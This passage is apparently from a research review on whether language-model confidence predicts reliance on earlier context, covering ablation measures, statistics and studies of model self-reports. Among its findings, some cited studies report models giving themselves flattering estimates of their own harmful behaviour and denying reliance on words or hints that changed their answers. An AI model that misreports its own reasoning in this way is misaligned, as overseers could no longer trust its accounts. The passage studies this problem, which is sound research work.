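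The difference matters because the two scores should have opposite signs. For an ideal model, the mean KL shift is $H(q) - \mathbb{E}[H(p)]$. If the model is already nearly certain without the extra text, $H(q)$ is small and the prediction can't move much on average, so confidence before the context should go with smaller shifts. *Focus on the Core* (2026) makes this argument for masked diffusion models and gives a proof that the entropy of the earlier prediction is an upper limit on the Jensen-Shannon divergence from one step to the next. The paper states this limit for every step, but it holds only on average. In the café example, the prediction without the earlier text had an entropy of 0.394 nats, but the JSD was 0.526 on the slip that left "cocoa" and "cider" equally likely.

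Higher confidence in the full run means a lower $H(p)$, which has a minus sign in the formula, so confidence should rise with the size of the shift. Words that became certain because of distant text should combine high confidence with heavy reliance. *Large language models and the entropy of English* shows something like this in the distribution of entropies. As the context grows, a peak appears near zero entropy because the model becomes almost certain of more tokens. This peak accounts for about half of the fall in average entropy. It doesn't appear at short context lengths, where certainty would probably come from spelling and grammar.

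A comparison by Sahin and colleagues gives a similar result. It covers 1,098 cases in which their method would have postponed one token and filled in another instead. After the reveal, predictions for the postponed tokens shifted by 0.793 on average, and their top probability rose by 0.092. Predictions for the replacements shifted by 0.230, and their top probability rose by 0.024. So larger shifts went with larger gains in confidence. However, a prediction can gain confidence and still end up less certain than one that never moved, as "comb" shows.

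Steering experiments suggest the opposite. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model is easier to steer towards another answer while its final answer is still uncertain. They had Llama-3.2 3B reason through multiple-choice questions and, at each token, sampled many continuations to estimate how likely each final answer still was. They then added a direction favoring a particular answer to the model's activations and measured how much more often the model chose that answer. In their main example, a question about profit and loss, steering worked fairly well until the model wrote the word "loss", after which it almost stopped working.

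In that example, steering success correlated at 0.57 with the original probability of the target answer, both on log scales. The average correlation over four examples was 0.64. Zur and colleagues conclude that models are easiest to steer when they are least certain, which would mean that an intervention moves the output less when the model is more confident.

Four examples are very few, and the researchers chose questions on which the model's answer was uncertain. The tokens within each example also aren't independent. If both curves drop once, at the same word, they will correlate strongly over 200 tokens even though the example contains only one event. The uncertainty is about the final answer, and a model can give two answers similar probabilities while giving "the" a very high probability as the next word. Steering leaves the text in place and tests how easily something new can change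 the model's prediction, whereas ablation tests what the existing prediction depends on.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, also found larger changes where models were less certain. They put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions and measured how much this changed the chance of a correct answer. The models' uncertainty without the extra text had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with the size of the change. But when they used separate trials to measure uncertainty and change, the correlation fell to 0.21.

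Shared noise explains the drop. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, but by bad luck gets it right in only 16 of 20 trials without the extra text. The model then looks less certain than it is. If it gets 19 of 20 right with the extra text, the text also seems to have raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points, although it had no effect. Any study that estimates confidence from repeated answers can have this problem, and splitting the trials solves it.

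These negative results are consistent with the argument that informative context raises confidence, because Zhang, Koyejo and Yang measured uncertainty before adding text, and Zur and colleagues measured it without the steering. The test that matters here uses confidence from the full run. A weak positive correlation seems the most likely result, because many confident tokens will still be like "comb".

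### Correlations between groups and within them

In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (October 2026), Resck, Sun and colleagues studied confidence and reliance in eight languages. They asked models multiple-choice questions and had them write out their reasoning before answering. Because the reasoning is also earlier text, they could test how much the answer depended on it. They cut the reasoning to its first third, replaced it with dots, swapped one word for its opposite or rewrote most of it, and measured how far the log-probability of the model's original answer fell. They call this measure faithfulness. It is close to context reliance, but it tracks a single answer rather than the whole distribution. They used the same 1,347 questions in every language and tested versions of Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Aya with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

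For one-word swaps on knowledge questions, average confidence and average reliance had a correlation of −0.97 across the eight languages. Among answers in the same language, the correlation was −0.01.

This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across groups disappears or reverses within them. Resck and colleagues suggest that the models have learned less in languages with little training text, such as Yoruba. In those languages they are less confident and more often have to follow their written reasoning because they can't recall the answer. In English they can usually recall it, so they ignore the swapped word. The language affects both confidence and reliance, so their averages correlate across languages. But within English, an answer with lower confidence is no more likely to depend on the reasoning.

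A study of tokens can have the same problem with documents. The table has three invented tokens from a recipe and three from a poem.

| | Confidence | KL shift, nats |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 |
| Poem | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.9 |

Within each text the correlation is zero, but over all six tokens it is −0.88. The reason is that the covariance has two parts. With $g$ for the document a token comes from,

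$$\mathrm{Cov}(c, d) = \mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{Cov}(c, d \mid g)] + \mathrm{Cov}(\mathbb{E}[c \mid g],\; \mathbb{E}[d \mid g])$$

The first term is the average covariance within documents, which is zero here, and the second comes from the differences between the documents' averages. A study should report the two separately. The correlation between documents could help decide which documents to ablate, but only the correlation within documents can help find the tokens in a document that depend on distant text.

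Resck and colleagues repeated the comparison over 216 combinations of reliance measure, intervention, confidence score and question type. Ignoring sign, the correlations averaged 0.47 between languages and 0.06 within them. The between-language figure is less impressive given that eight pairs of unrelated numbers would average about 0.31 by chance. The within-language figure may be too low, because the models gave their own answers a median probability of 1.00, so confidence probably varied little among answers in the same language. The models also produced usable reasoning and answers for 97% of the English questions but only 35% of the Yoruba ones, and the missing answers might have changed the correlations.

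Adjusting for confidence had very different effects on the link between a language's resources and the model's reliance on earlier context, depending on the confidence score. On knowledge questions, adjusting for the probability of the final answer removed 87% of the link for one-word swaps, while adjusting for entropy over the same answer tokens made it 15% stronger.

They also separated how often reliance occurs from how strong it is. Swapping a word noticeably changed the answer's probability for 4% of the English answers and 35% of the Yoruba ones, but these changes weren't significantly larger in Yoruba. It would make sense to separate the frequency and size of KL shifts in the same way.

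On knowledge questions, the average rank correlation between reliance and a language's resources also varied by model family. It was −0.51 for Gemma, −0.49 for Aya, −0.36 for Llama and 0.04 for Qwen. The study included only one model from each family, so the Qwen result may not hold for other Qwen models.

### Testing a difference between two families

Suppose the correlation between confidence and the KL shift is 0.6 in one family and 0.3 in another. Both numbers are invented. To keep the calculation simple, assume that each correlation comes from 50 independent documents with one token each. Fisher's transformation gives

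$$z = \frac{\operatorname{artanh}(0.6) - \operatorname{artanh}(0.3)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{47} + \frac{1}{47}}} = \frac{0.693 - 0.310}{0.206} \approx 1.86$$

The test statistic for this difference is below 1.96, the usual 5% threshold, even though one correlation is twice the other. The 95% intervals are wide, from 0.39 to 0.75 for the first family and from 0.02 to 0.53 for the second. A study would need about 110 documents per family to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

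With 20 tokens from each of 50 documents, a researcher might enter a sample size of 1,000 instead of 50 and get a $z$ of 8.6. That would be correct only if tokens from the same document were no more related than tokens from different documents. The right value usually lies between the results for 50 and 1,000, and the bootstrap over documents estimates it. When both families are tested on the same documents, the formula above doesn't apply, because it assumes two independent samples. Each bootstrap draw should then use the same documents for both families and record the difference between the two correlations.

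Measurement noise can also create a difference or hide one. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between tokens. If the errors in confidence and the shift are unrelated to each other and to the true values, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_c R_d}$$

where $R_c$ and $R_d$ are the reliabilities of the confidence score and the shift. With a true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the observed correlation is $0.6 \times \sqrt{0.45}$, or about 0.40. If the shift had a reliability of 0.9 in another family, the same true correlation would appear as 0.54.

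The shift may plausibly have low reliability even though the computation is nearly deterministic, because the result depends on how the context is removed. Its reliability can be estimated by correlating the shifts from masking with the shifts from deletion for the same tokens, but only if the two methods' errors are independent. Dividing the observed correlation between confidence and shift by the square root of the product of their reliabilities gives a corrected correlation, though this adds uncertainty. The correction also fails when the errors are shared, as they were for the correlation that fell from 0.66 to 0.21.

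Even a clear difference between two models doesn't establish a difference between their families. The comparison needs several models from each family, preferably of matching sizes, and the gap between families should be larger than the gaps within them. Some variation comes from the random seed used in training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) measures the KL divergence between models that differ only in their seed, and breaks it down by word frequency and part of speech. Computing the correlation between confidence and reliance for several seeds of one model would show how much that correlation varies by chance.

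Specific findings may not transfer between model families either. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang compared which questions irrelevant text affected in each of eight models. The average correlation between models was 0.00 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Relevant text may have more consistent effects.

### What could cause a real difference

If a difference remains after these checks, it could still have causes that have little to do with how well confidence tracks reliance. The best way to tell these causes apart is to change one thing at a time.

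**Tokenizer.** One family may treat "Brandt" as a single token while another splits it in two. The second piece is usually easy to predict from the first, so splitting adds tokens with high confidence and small shifts, which lowers the correlation. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by using only the first token of each word as a target. The comparison also needs to remove the same number of characters for each family, because 32 tokens cover more text with some tokenizers than with others. If the tokenizer causes the difference between families, that difference should be small for words both families keep whole and large for words only one splits.

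Comparing each family's base and chat models keeps the tokenizer and architecture fixed while post-training varies. If the families' results differ only for the chat models, post-training is the likely cause. Verbalized confidence also varies between families, but needs a separate test.

**Logit scale.** Sharper logits can raise both confidence and the shift without the model relying more on earlier context. Qwen3 8B may have had sharper logits than the other models in *Large language models and the entropy of English*. Its average surprise on the real text was about the same as theirs, but its entropy was consistently lower than its surprise, whereas the two agreed closely for the other models at long context lengths. This gap doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of Qwen models, because Lufkin and colleagues found close agreement between entropy and surprise in Qwen3.5 base models. One test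 is to choose the temperature for each model that minimizes its surprise on separate text, apply it to both the full and ablated runs, and recompute the correlation. A difference due only to logit scale should mostly disappear. Post-training can also change the scale, so this test should come before the comparison of base and chat models.

Models show high confidence but small shifts on text they have memorized, which lowers the correlation. This makes old novels a risky choice, although several of the studies above use them. Comparing old texts with texts published after every model's training data ended, matched for genre and length, can show whether memorization affects the results. *Large language models and the entropy of English* included dated BBC news articles for this purpose. If the families differ only on the old texts, memorization is the likely cause.

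One model family may be better at finding and using distant information. A test for this would place an invented fact, which no model can have memorized, at several distances from the target, such as 100, 500 and 2,000 tokens. The fact would use names that every tokenizer splits in the same way. If context use explains the difference between families, they should be similar at short distances and differ more at longer ones, even after temperature matching. A difference in logit scale would appear at every distance.

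**Self-knowledge.** Informative context raises a model's confidence whether or not the model keeps track of where the information came from. Confidence and reliance on context can therefore correlate strongly even if the model doesn't know when it depends on earlier text. A test for that knowledge has to look for information about reliance beyond what confidence already provides. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, ran a similar test for the quality of predictions, using probes, which are simple models trained to read information from a network's activations. Across 13 models in six families, controlling for confidence removed 57.7% of the probes' signal on average, and how much remained depended on the architecture and training recipe.

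For reliance, one would train a probe to predict the KL shift from the full run's activations, then test it on new documents by comparing tokens with the same confidence, type and position. If the probe succeeds in one family and fails in another, the first family's activations contain information about reliance that its confidence doesn't show. The model still might not be able to report that information. Testing this requires asking the model directly, and Jiang and colleagues found that Qwen and Gemma also differ when asked.

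## Asking the model which words it relied on

We can ask the model which words it relied on instead of inferring this from its confidence. In the parcel sentence, we would ask whether deleting the first "Brandt" would change the next word. The ablation shows that it would, so the correct answer is yes. For "comb", deleting "insurers" changes almost nothing, so the correct answer is no.

Unlike a correlation between confidence and the KL shift, this tests whether the model can say which words its prediction depended on.

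Plain accuracy is a poor way to score these reports because most words make little difference to the prediction. If deleting a word changes the prediction in 5% of cases, a model that always answers no is right 95% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the model's accuracy on words that mattered with its accuracy on words that didn't, so always giving the same answer scores 0.5.

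Even a high score wouldn't prove self-knowledge, because a person or another language model could also see where the surname came from by reading the parcel sentence. The most informative cases are the ones a reader would get wrong, such as when deleting "hard" from "hard-working" took GPT-5.2 from always right to almost always wrong.

### Words that models say made no difference

Jiang and colleagues tested two Qwen-3.5 models and two Gemma-3 models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, on 100 questions from each of three sets: GSM8K (school math), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MMLU (exam questions). The procedure had four steps:

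1. The model writes out its reasoning.
2. For each word of the reasoning, the researchers delete one earlier word at a time and compute the JSD between the next-token distributions with and without it.
3. They keep the deletions that change the top token, provided that the word the model actually wrote was on top in one of the two runs. The deleted word is called a pivot word.
4. They show the same model the problem and the reasoning so far, with the pivot word marked. They tell it which word came next and ask whether that word would change if the marked word were deleted.

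Every pivot word changed the top prediction, so "no" is always the wrong answer. The Qwen models answered "no" for 31.3% to 79.7% of pivot words, depending on the model and the question set, and the Gemma models for 10.7% to 46.4%. Larger models weren't reliably better. The larger Gemma model answered "no" for more pivot words than the smaller one on both GSM8K and MMLU.

In one example, the smallest Qwen model had written "While they are not a", and its top prediction for the next word was "complete", at 14.4%. Deleting an "and" from 17 words earlier lowered "complete" to 8.5% and made "significant" the top prediction, at 12.1%. When asked, the model answered that the deletion would make no difference.

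This is largely excusable because the two words were nearly tied. With the other tokens grouped together, the KL shift is only about 0.02 nats, compared with 6.36 for "Brandt". Near-ties are much easier to overturn than confident predictions, so a sample of pivot words probably contains many uncertain predictions, and the denial rates may not apply to confident ones.

Jiang and colleagues asked the word-level question only about pivot words, which also weakens the comparison between families. They didn't measure how often each model answers yes about words that don't matter, and a model that always answered yes would have a denial rate of zero. The Gemma models may describe their own predictions more accurately than the Qwen models do, or they may just answer yes more often.

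Human annotators looked at 150 pivot words that the smallest Qwen model had dismissed, and called 87% of them superfluous to the reasoning. Jiang and colleagues take this as support for the model's verdicts. But a word like "and" can add little to an argument even when deleting it would change the next word. The model may have been judging relevance to the argument, in which case its denials are sensible but don't show whether its predictions depended on those words. The check was also small, with three co-authors as the annotators and only one of them labeling each word.

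Comparisons with outside judges also suggest that the verdicts come from reading the text. GPT-5.6 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite had no access to the computation inside Qwen or Gemma, so they answered the same questions about a sample of GSM8K pivot words using only the text. Their agreement with the original model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.55 to 0.66. They agreed with each other more, at 0.68 to 0.72.

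Jiang and colleagues also asked models about whole responses. They deleted one word of the prompt at a time and kept the words whose removal changed the response's average log-probability by at least 0.1 nats per token. Models denied relying on 9.1% to 68.0% of these words. This result is harder to interpret because the instructions described common words such as "the" and "and" as almost always filler, which pushes models to deny relying on them. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test a neutral version of the instructions.

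The verdicts can still be used to improve accuracy. On GSM8K, the smallest Qwen model got 72.3% of the questions right. The researchers then found the most influential prompt word that the model had labeled irrelevant, zeroed that word's cache entries and had the model answer again. Accuracy rose to 81.2%. Zeroing the most influential word regardless of the verdict lowered accuracy to 44.2%, probably because that word was often a number the calculation needed. So the model can identify which words a solution needs. Verdicts from outside judges worked slightly better, raising accuracy to 82.7% and 83.0%, which again suggests that the verdicts depend on knowledge of the problem and not of the model itself.

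### Choosing the part that mattered most

A multiple-choice question removes the advantage of always saying yes. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) use one in a task called component attribution. They divide a prompt into three parts, remove each in turn and sample several answers. The model then has to pick the part whose removal would change its answer the most.

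One prompt was about a 360-piece jigsaw puzzle. Kalinda places 4 pieces a minute and her mother places half as many, so together they need 60 minutes. The question was how many hours they need, and it was followed by an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculated answer. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 1 every time, despite the instruction.

| Part removed | Five sampled answers | Share changed |
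|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | |
| A. Puzzle size and working speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% |
| B. Request for an answer in hours | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 100% |
| C. Instruction to give a smaller number | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0% |

The correct choice is B, but the model chose C. It reasoned that the instruction would push its answer below 1 and that removing the instruction would bring the answer back to 1, even though it had ignored the instruction all five times.

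The row for A shows a weakness in scoring by counting changed answers. Without the puzzle size and the speeds, the model can't calculate the answer, but it usually still answered 1, apparently because a small number of hours is a natural guess. The score therefore makes the model look almost independent of the facts in the question. Measuring the KL shift at the answer token would probably show a larger effect, since the model should be less certain of a guessed 1 than a calculated 1.

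Six leading models averaged 0.812 on this task, and between 0.787 and 0.820 with three other wordings. A model could score well without using any information about the particular prompt if one kind of component usually matters most, so Zeng and colleagues subtract the score of a simple rule that uses only the overall distribution of correct answers. They call the difference skill. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill of 18 models across nine kinds of questions about a model's own behavior, at only 0.147.

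Reinforcement learning on such questions made a Llama, a Qwen and a GPT-OSS model better at answering them on average, and some of the improvement carried over to kinds of questions that weren't in the training. But a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behavior better than a trained Llama model did. Between Qwen and GPT-OSS, each predicted its own behavior better than the other did. The gains may still come mostly from a better general understanding of how prompts affect language models.

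### Training on counterfactual answers

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked models to say when they had taken an answer from the prompt. Each prompt contained a question and information pointing to a particular answer, such as a suggestion from the user. The model had to end its reply with a line stating what it had relied on, or "none".

To check that line, the researchers asked the question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it in at most one of the reruns. They counted it as non-influential if the model gave the suggested answer in at least three reruns or hadn't originally given it. They left out the cases in between.

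This definition is narrower than context reliance. A suggestion that raises the probability of an answer from 0.80 to 0.99 would usually count as non-influential, even though the KL shift is clearly above zero.

Eleven leading models had balanced accuracies between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine acknowledged only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so its balanced accuracy was about 0.53.

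Their training method, CREDIT, uses the reruns as labels. The researchers take the model's own replies and correct the final line, leaving the reasoning and the answer unchanged. If the suggestion was influential, they write that it was and that the model would not have given this answer without it. Otherwise, they write "none". They then fine-tune the model on the corrected replies.

Training raised balanced accuracy for user suggestions from 0.49 to 0.86 in Qwen3-8B, from 0.80 to 0.90 in Qwen3-14B, and from 0.60 to 0.87 and 0.62 to 0.85 in two distilled DeepSeek models. Qwen3-8B stayed at 0.50 when the labels were shuffled among the training examples, so learning the format wasn't enough. The untrained model scored 0.51 when told to name only information that had changed its answer. When the model was instead trained to mention the influence in its reasoning, the reasoning reached 0.74,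 but the final line, which is the part a user sees, stayed at 0.50.

A simple rule scored 0.76 to 0.89 on this task by attributing an answer to the suggestion whenever the two matched. It worked because models rarely give a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. A harder test uses only answers that match the suggestion, so the rule scores 0.50. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on this test from 0.49 to 0.77, so the model had learned more than to check for a match.

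The training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. The table gives Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy for three of these and for three kinds of information that weren't in the training.

| Source of the information | In training? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | Yes | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Tool output | Yes | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | Yes | 0.56 | 0.81 |
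| Metadata attached to the question | No | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Claimed expertise | No | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Note in the system prompt | No | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Rewording the templates reduced the gain for metadata from 0.24 to 0.04 and the gain for claimed expertise from 0.11 to 0.08. Results were better on longer passages arguing for a wrong answer, where accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84, depending on the training run. When the prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information, accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.75, but the Qwen models still acknowledged another AI's answer in only 8% to 9% of the cases where it had influenced them.

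Training Qwen3-8B on user suggestions alone lowered its accuracy on tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53. The model had learned to write either "your suggested answer" or "none", and for a tool output it usually wrote "none". A test on user suggestions alone would have shown only a large improvement.

### What an accurate report would show

Zhou and colleagues don't claim that their models introspect. A model could learn that it tends to need help with obscure trivia but not with famous facts, and write its final line accordingly. That line would often be right even if it used no information from the computation that produced the answer. Researchers disagree about how much language models can introspect.

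In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves are mostly generic. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations. One evaluation, for example, measured how often each model gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back. They calculated a separate rate for each school subject or scenario, then asked the models to predict these rates.

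| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with behavior |
|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, given a description | 0.04 |
| Model asked about itself, shown the actual test questions | 0.24 |
| Model asked about capable AI agents in general, shown the questions | 0.28 |
| Average of what other models said about themselves, shown the questions | 0.35 |

Predictions improved when the model saw the questions, but not when it was asked about itself. A model's predictions fit other models' behavior almost as well as its own, with correlations of 0.25 for other models and 0.27 for itself. The word "you" mainly made the predictions more flattering, with models giving themselves rates of harmful behavior 0.15 lower than they gave AI agents in general. On some evaluations all the models acted alike, so there was little individual behavior to predict, but self-reports were also poor on evaluations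 where the models differed a lot.

These are forecasts about behavior across many situations. A model that can't forecast its general tendencies might still report accurately on the narrower question of whether one word influenced one prediction.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) examines something closer to context reliance. It revisits an experiment in which models predicted how strongly they favored memory or context when the two conflicted, such as when a prompt claimed that the capital of France was Rome. Researchers had calculated the correct labels from the models' activations, and each label was one of three levels. Llama 3 70B was right 54% of the time about the strength of the claim in the context, which had been taken as evidence of introspection.

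Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the input embeddings of the two names, "France" and "Rome", which are the fixed numbers that represent each token before the network processes it. The classifier was right 55% of the time. For Gemma 3 27B, the classifier scored 50% and the model scored 42%. Names that appear often in training text may be harder to override, and anyone could learn that pattern without access to the model's activations. The classifier had up to 450 training examples, while the models had only 30 in the prompt. The comparison shows that succeeding on the task doesn't require introspection, but it doesn't prove that the models relied on the names.

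They also revisited an experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in which Claude models sometimes detected that researchers had injected a concept into their activations. They added a condition in which they left the activations unchanged and used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injection anyway, and they couldn't reliably tell the two conditions apart even when the question offered both as options. The models may detect only that something is unusual.

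For Singh and colleagues, introspection in the strong sense also requires the model to represent something about its own representations, which an accurate report alone can't establish. A program that prints "altered" whenever some number passes a threshold could be perfectly accurate without monitoring anything. This distinction matters for claims about machine minds, but someone who only wants to know whether "Brandt" came from the top of the page could use any report that stayed accurate on new text, however the model produced it.

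Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested whether models can report changes to their own computation. He altered parts of the activations in eight open models and asked each model whether anything had changed. In sham runs, he asked the same question without altering anything. The models' answers distinguished real interventions from shams with an AUROC of about 0.5007, which is chance level.

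The information was present in the models' activations. A linear probe used them to detect the alterations with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, and a model fine-tuned to make this kind of report was almost perfect. So the models without this fine-tuning failed because the information didn't reach their answers.

In one case, a model's confidence apparently responded to a change that its answer didn't reflect. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its confidence in that answer was lower after a real intervention, with an AUROC of 0.647. This isn't evidence that confidence tracks reliance on text, because Ferrara altered activations and left the words in place, and altering activations may make a model less confident about everything.

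The best evidence that models have some access to which words they relied on comes from training. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the results of several kinds of experiments, including input ablations. In one ablation, a multiple-choice question comes with the line "Hint: B", and the model has to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. Across the experiments, a model generally learned to explain itself better than a different model learned to explain it, even when the other model was more capable.

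How much of this is special access depends on the comparison model. In the part of the study about what internal features represent, Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions predicted its own activations with a score of 49.7, compared with 21.1 for Qwen3-8B's descriptions. But Llama-3-8B, a close relative, scored 49.3. That task also fed one model's internal vectors into the other, which favors models with similar internals. Input ablation uses only text, so an advantage there would be more relevant to reliance reports, though it would still need a comparison with a close relative.

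A model can also learn to report its internal state accurately without basing the reports on that state. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to report the activation of one of its own neurons at a given token. On ordinary text, the reports matched the true values well. The researchers then replaced the neuron's value with a random one as the model ran. For neurons in late layers, the reports mostly failed to follow the new values, except at the last token positions. The model had learned to guess the activation from the surrounding text, a failure the researchers call causal bypass.

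They reduced this by also training on the replaced values. The model can't guess a random value from the text, so it has to read the neuron. The reports then matched the replaced values much more closely, stayed accurate on ordinary text and were more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. The skill carried over to new token positions but not to neurons or layers missing from the training.

Training on ablation results could produce the same bypass. A model might learn that deleting a number usually changes the prediction and deleting "the" usually doesn't, and so get most questions right without any information about its own predictions. A researcher could test this by masking attention to the first "Brandt" while leaving the word in the text, so that the final prediction can't draw on it. Deleting the word would then not change the prediction, though the text would still suggest that it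 should. If the model still answered that the deletion would matter, its report probably came from reading the text.

Training can make a model's reports about which words it relied on more accurate, but it isn't clear that models learn to detect their own reliance. If they instead infer it from patterns in the text, their reports will tend to fail where those patterns don't hold, which is also where a user would most need accurate reports.

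### Controls for a reliance report

A second model should answer the same questions about the first model's ablations, as a control. The best choice is a near twin, such as a model that differs only in its random seed. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) used this approach with 21 open models. The models were asked which of two words better continued a text, or which of two sentences was more grammatical, and their answers were compared with the probabilities they assigned. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but showed no extra agreement with its own. If a near twin predicts the effect of deleting "Brandt" just as well as the first model does, the first model's report is not evidence that it has special access to its own processing. Asking the model about AI systems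 in general, as Blandfort and Pawar did, is an easier version of this control.

For every influential word, the test should include a "sham" word of the same type, at a similar distance, whose deletion makes no measurable difference. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether it relied on 70% of the influential words and 60% of the shams. Its denial rate is only 30%, but its balanced accuracy is 0.55, close to chance. It is best to leave words with borderline effects out of this score, as Zhou and colleagues did, because a small change in the prompt could move them from one group to the other.

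Zeng and colleagues tried three alternative wordings, which changed the average score over five tasks by at most 0.020, so wording doesn't always matter much. Examples in the prompt can matter more. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad altered the activations of three open models and asked them about affect-like states. When the prompt contained example answers from a different source, the models' reports moved towards those answers even though the intervention was the same. A reliance test should therefore vary the examples as well as the phrasing, and it shouldn't tell the model which kinds of words are usually filler.

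The question also has to name the exact ablation. Konrad found that tying the question explicitly to the intervention made the misleading examples less influential. For reliance, it can decide which answer is correct. Take the version of the parcel story that names Ottoline Brandt twice before the final "Ottoline":

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Did you rely on the sender's surname? | Yes |
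| Would the next word change if only the first "Brandt" were deleted? | No |
| Would it change if both were deleted? | Yes |

A model that answers yes to the vague question is right about the name, but its answer would score as wrong under leave-one-out ablation. The question should therefore quote the word, specify which copy, state that everything else stays the same and define what counts as a change. Asking how far the probability of "Brandt" would fall is even better, because the answer doesn't depend on near-ties. Researchers can also compare the number the model gives for each word with the measured shift, to see whether the model's answers add anything to what token confidence already predicts.

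## Deciding when confidence can stand in for ablation

Confidence can be useful even if it tracks reliance imperfectly. Many wrong guesses are acceptable when deciding where to start in a million tokens, but an audit of a single answer has to be right about that answer. A system that decides when to look something up may not need to measure reliance at all.

### Auditing whether an answer came from a document

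Air Canada had to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave false information about bereavement fares. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) cites the case to show why a company needs to know whether an answer came from its own documents or from the model's training. A model can be highly confident in an answer from either source, so the company can't use high confidence to tell which one it was.

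A model can also be confident when the document it was given is wrong. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, asked three models questions with no passage, with a correct passage, and with a passage that another model had rewritten to include plausible errors. They sampled 15 answers per question in each setting, then selected the questions that a model mostly got right without a passage and mostly got wrong with the false one. On these questions, the uncertainty scores clustered at lower values with the false passage. Correct passages also lowered uncertainty.

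Their uncertainty score uses raw logits, so adding ten to every logit would lower it without changing any probability. The published curves cover only the least uncertain tokens in each answer, which may not include the wrong name or date. But one of their examples shows the same effect in ordinary probabilities. When they asked Qwen2.5-7B who the US president was, it began its answer with "Joe", and the printed logits imply a top probability of about 0.98. After a false statement that an "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it began with "Ol", and the top probability rose to more than 0.9999.

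An ablation would show that the answer relied heavily on the false statement, but not whether to believe the answer. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes two answers that were faithful to retrieved web pages, one a joke in a forum thread and the other a satirical article. It argues that deciding whether to believe the document or the model requires both an estimate of how often documents are right in that setting and evidence about what the model knows.

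### Confidence before and after the document

When a document contradicts what a model learned in training, the model may follow the document or keep its own answer. Confidence before the document and confidence after it can give very different impressions of which will happen. In these two invented cases, the document gives a false answer:

| | Famous fact | Obscure fact |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the model's own answer, before | 0.98 | 0.30 |
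| Probability of the model's own answer, after | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the document's answer, before | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probability of the document's answer, after | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| KL shift, nats | 0.03 | 4.20 |

The top probability with the document is 0.95 in both cases, so it doesn't show which answer became most likely. The top probability without the document does differ between the cases, but measuring it requires the ablated run, and anyone who has that run can compute the KL shift directly.

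Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, studied stated confidence in such conflicts. Eight models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately, answered 200 factual questions, half about very well-known subjects and half about obscure ones. For each question, the model saw a false document, wrote out its reasoning, rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and then gave its final answer. It rated its confidence after seeing the document, and probably after settling on an answer.

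In six of the eight models, lower confidence was correlated with following the document, with correlations from −0.156 to −0.230. These correlations account for at most about 5% of the variation. For the two versions of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correlation was close to zero.

These figures combine results from several prompts. One told the models to answer only from the document, and they did so about 98% of the time. Without that instruction, the correlation on obscure facts was −0.726 for GPT-4o and −0.587 for Claude. Jeripity Venkata attributes Claude's overall result to a reversal when the prompt told it to use its own knowledge, but the −0.587 already includes answers to that prompt. The document-only prompt may explain more of the overall result, because a high rating under that prompt meant confidence in the document. Either way, a correlation found with one prompt may not hold with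 another.

The study also recorded whether models had answered correctly before seeing the document. On obscure facts, this had a correlation of only 0.134 with the later rating. The study didn't record how confident the models were at that stage, so it didn't test whether prior confidence predicts the choice. The main analysis left out answers that matched neither the document nor the truth. These were 22% to 51% of the answers about obscure facts, depending on the model.

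### Signals inside the model

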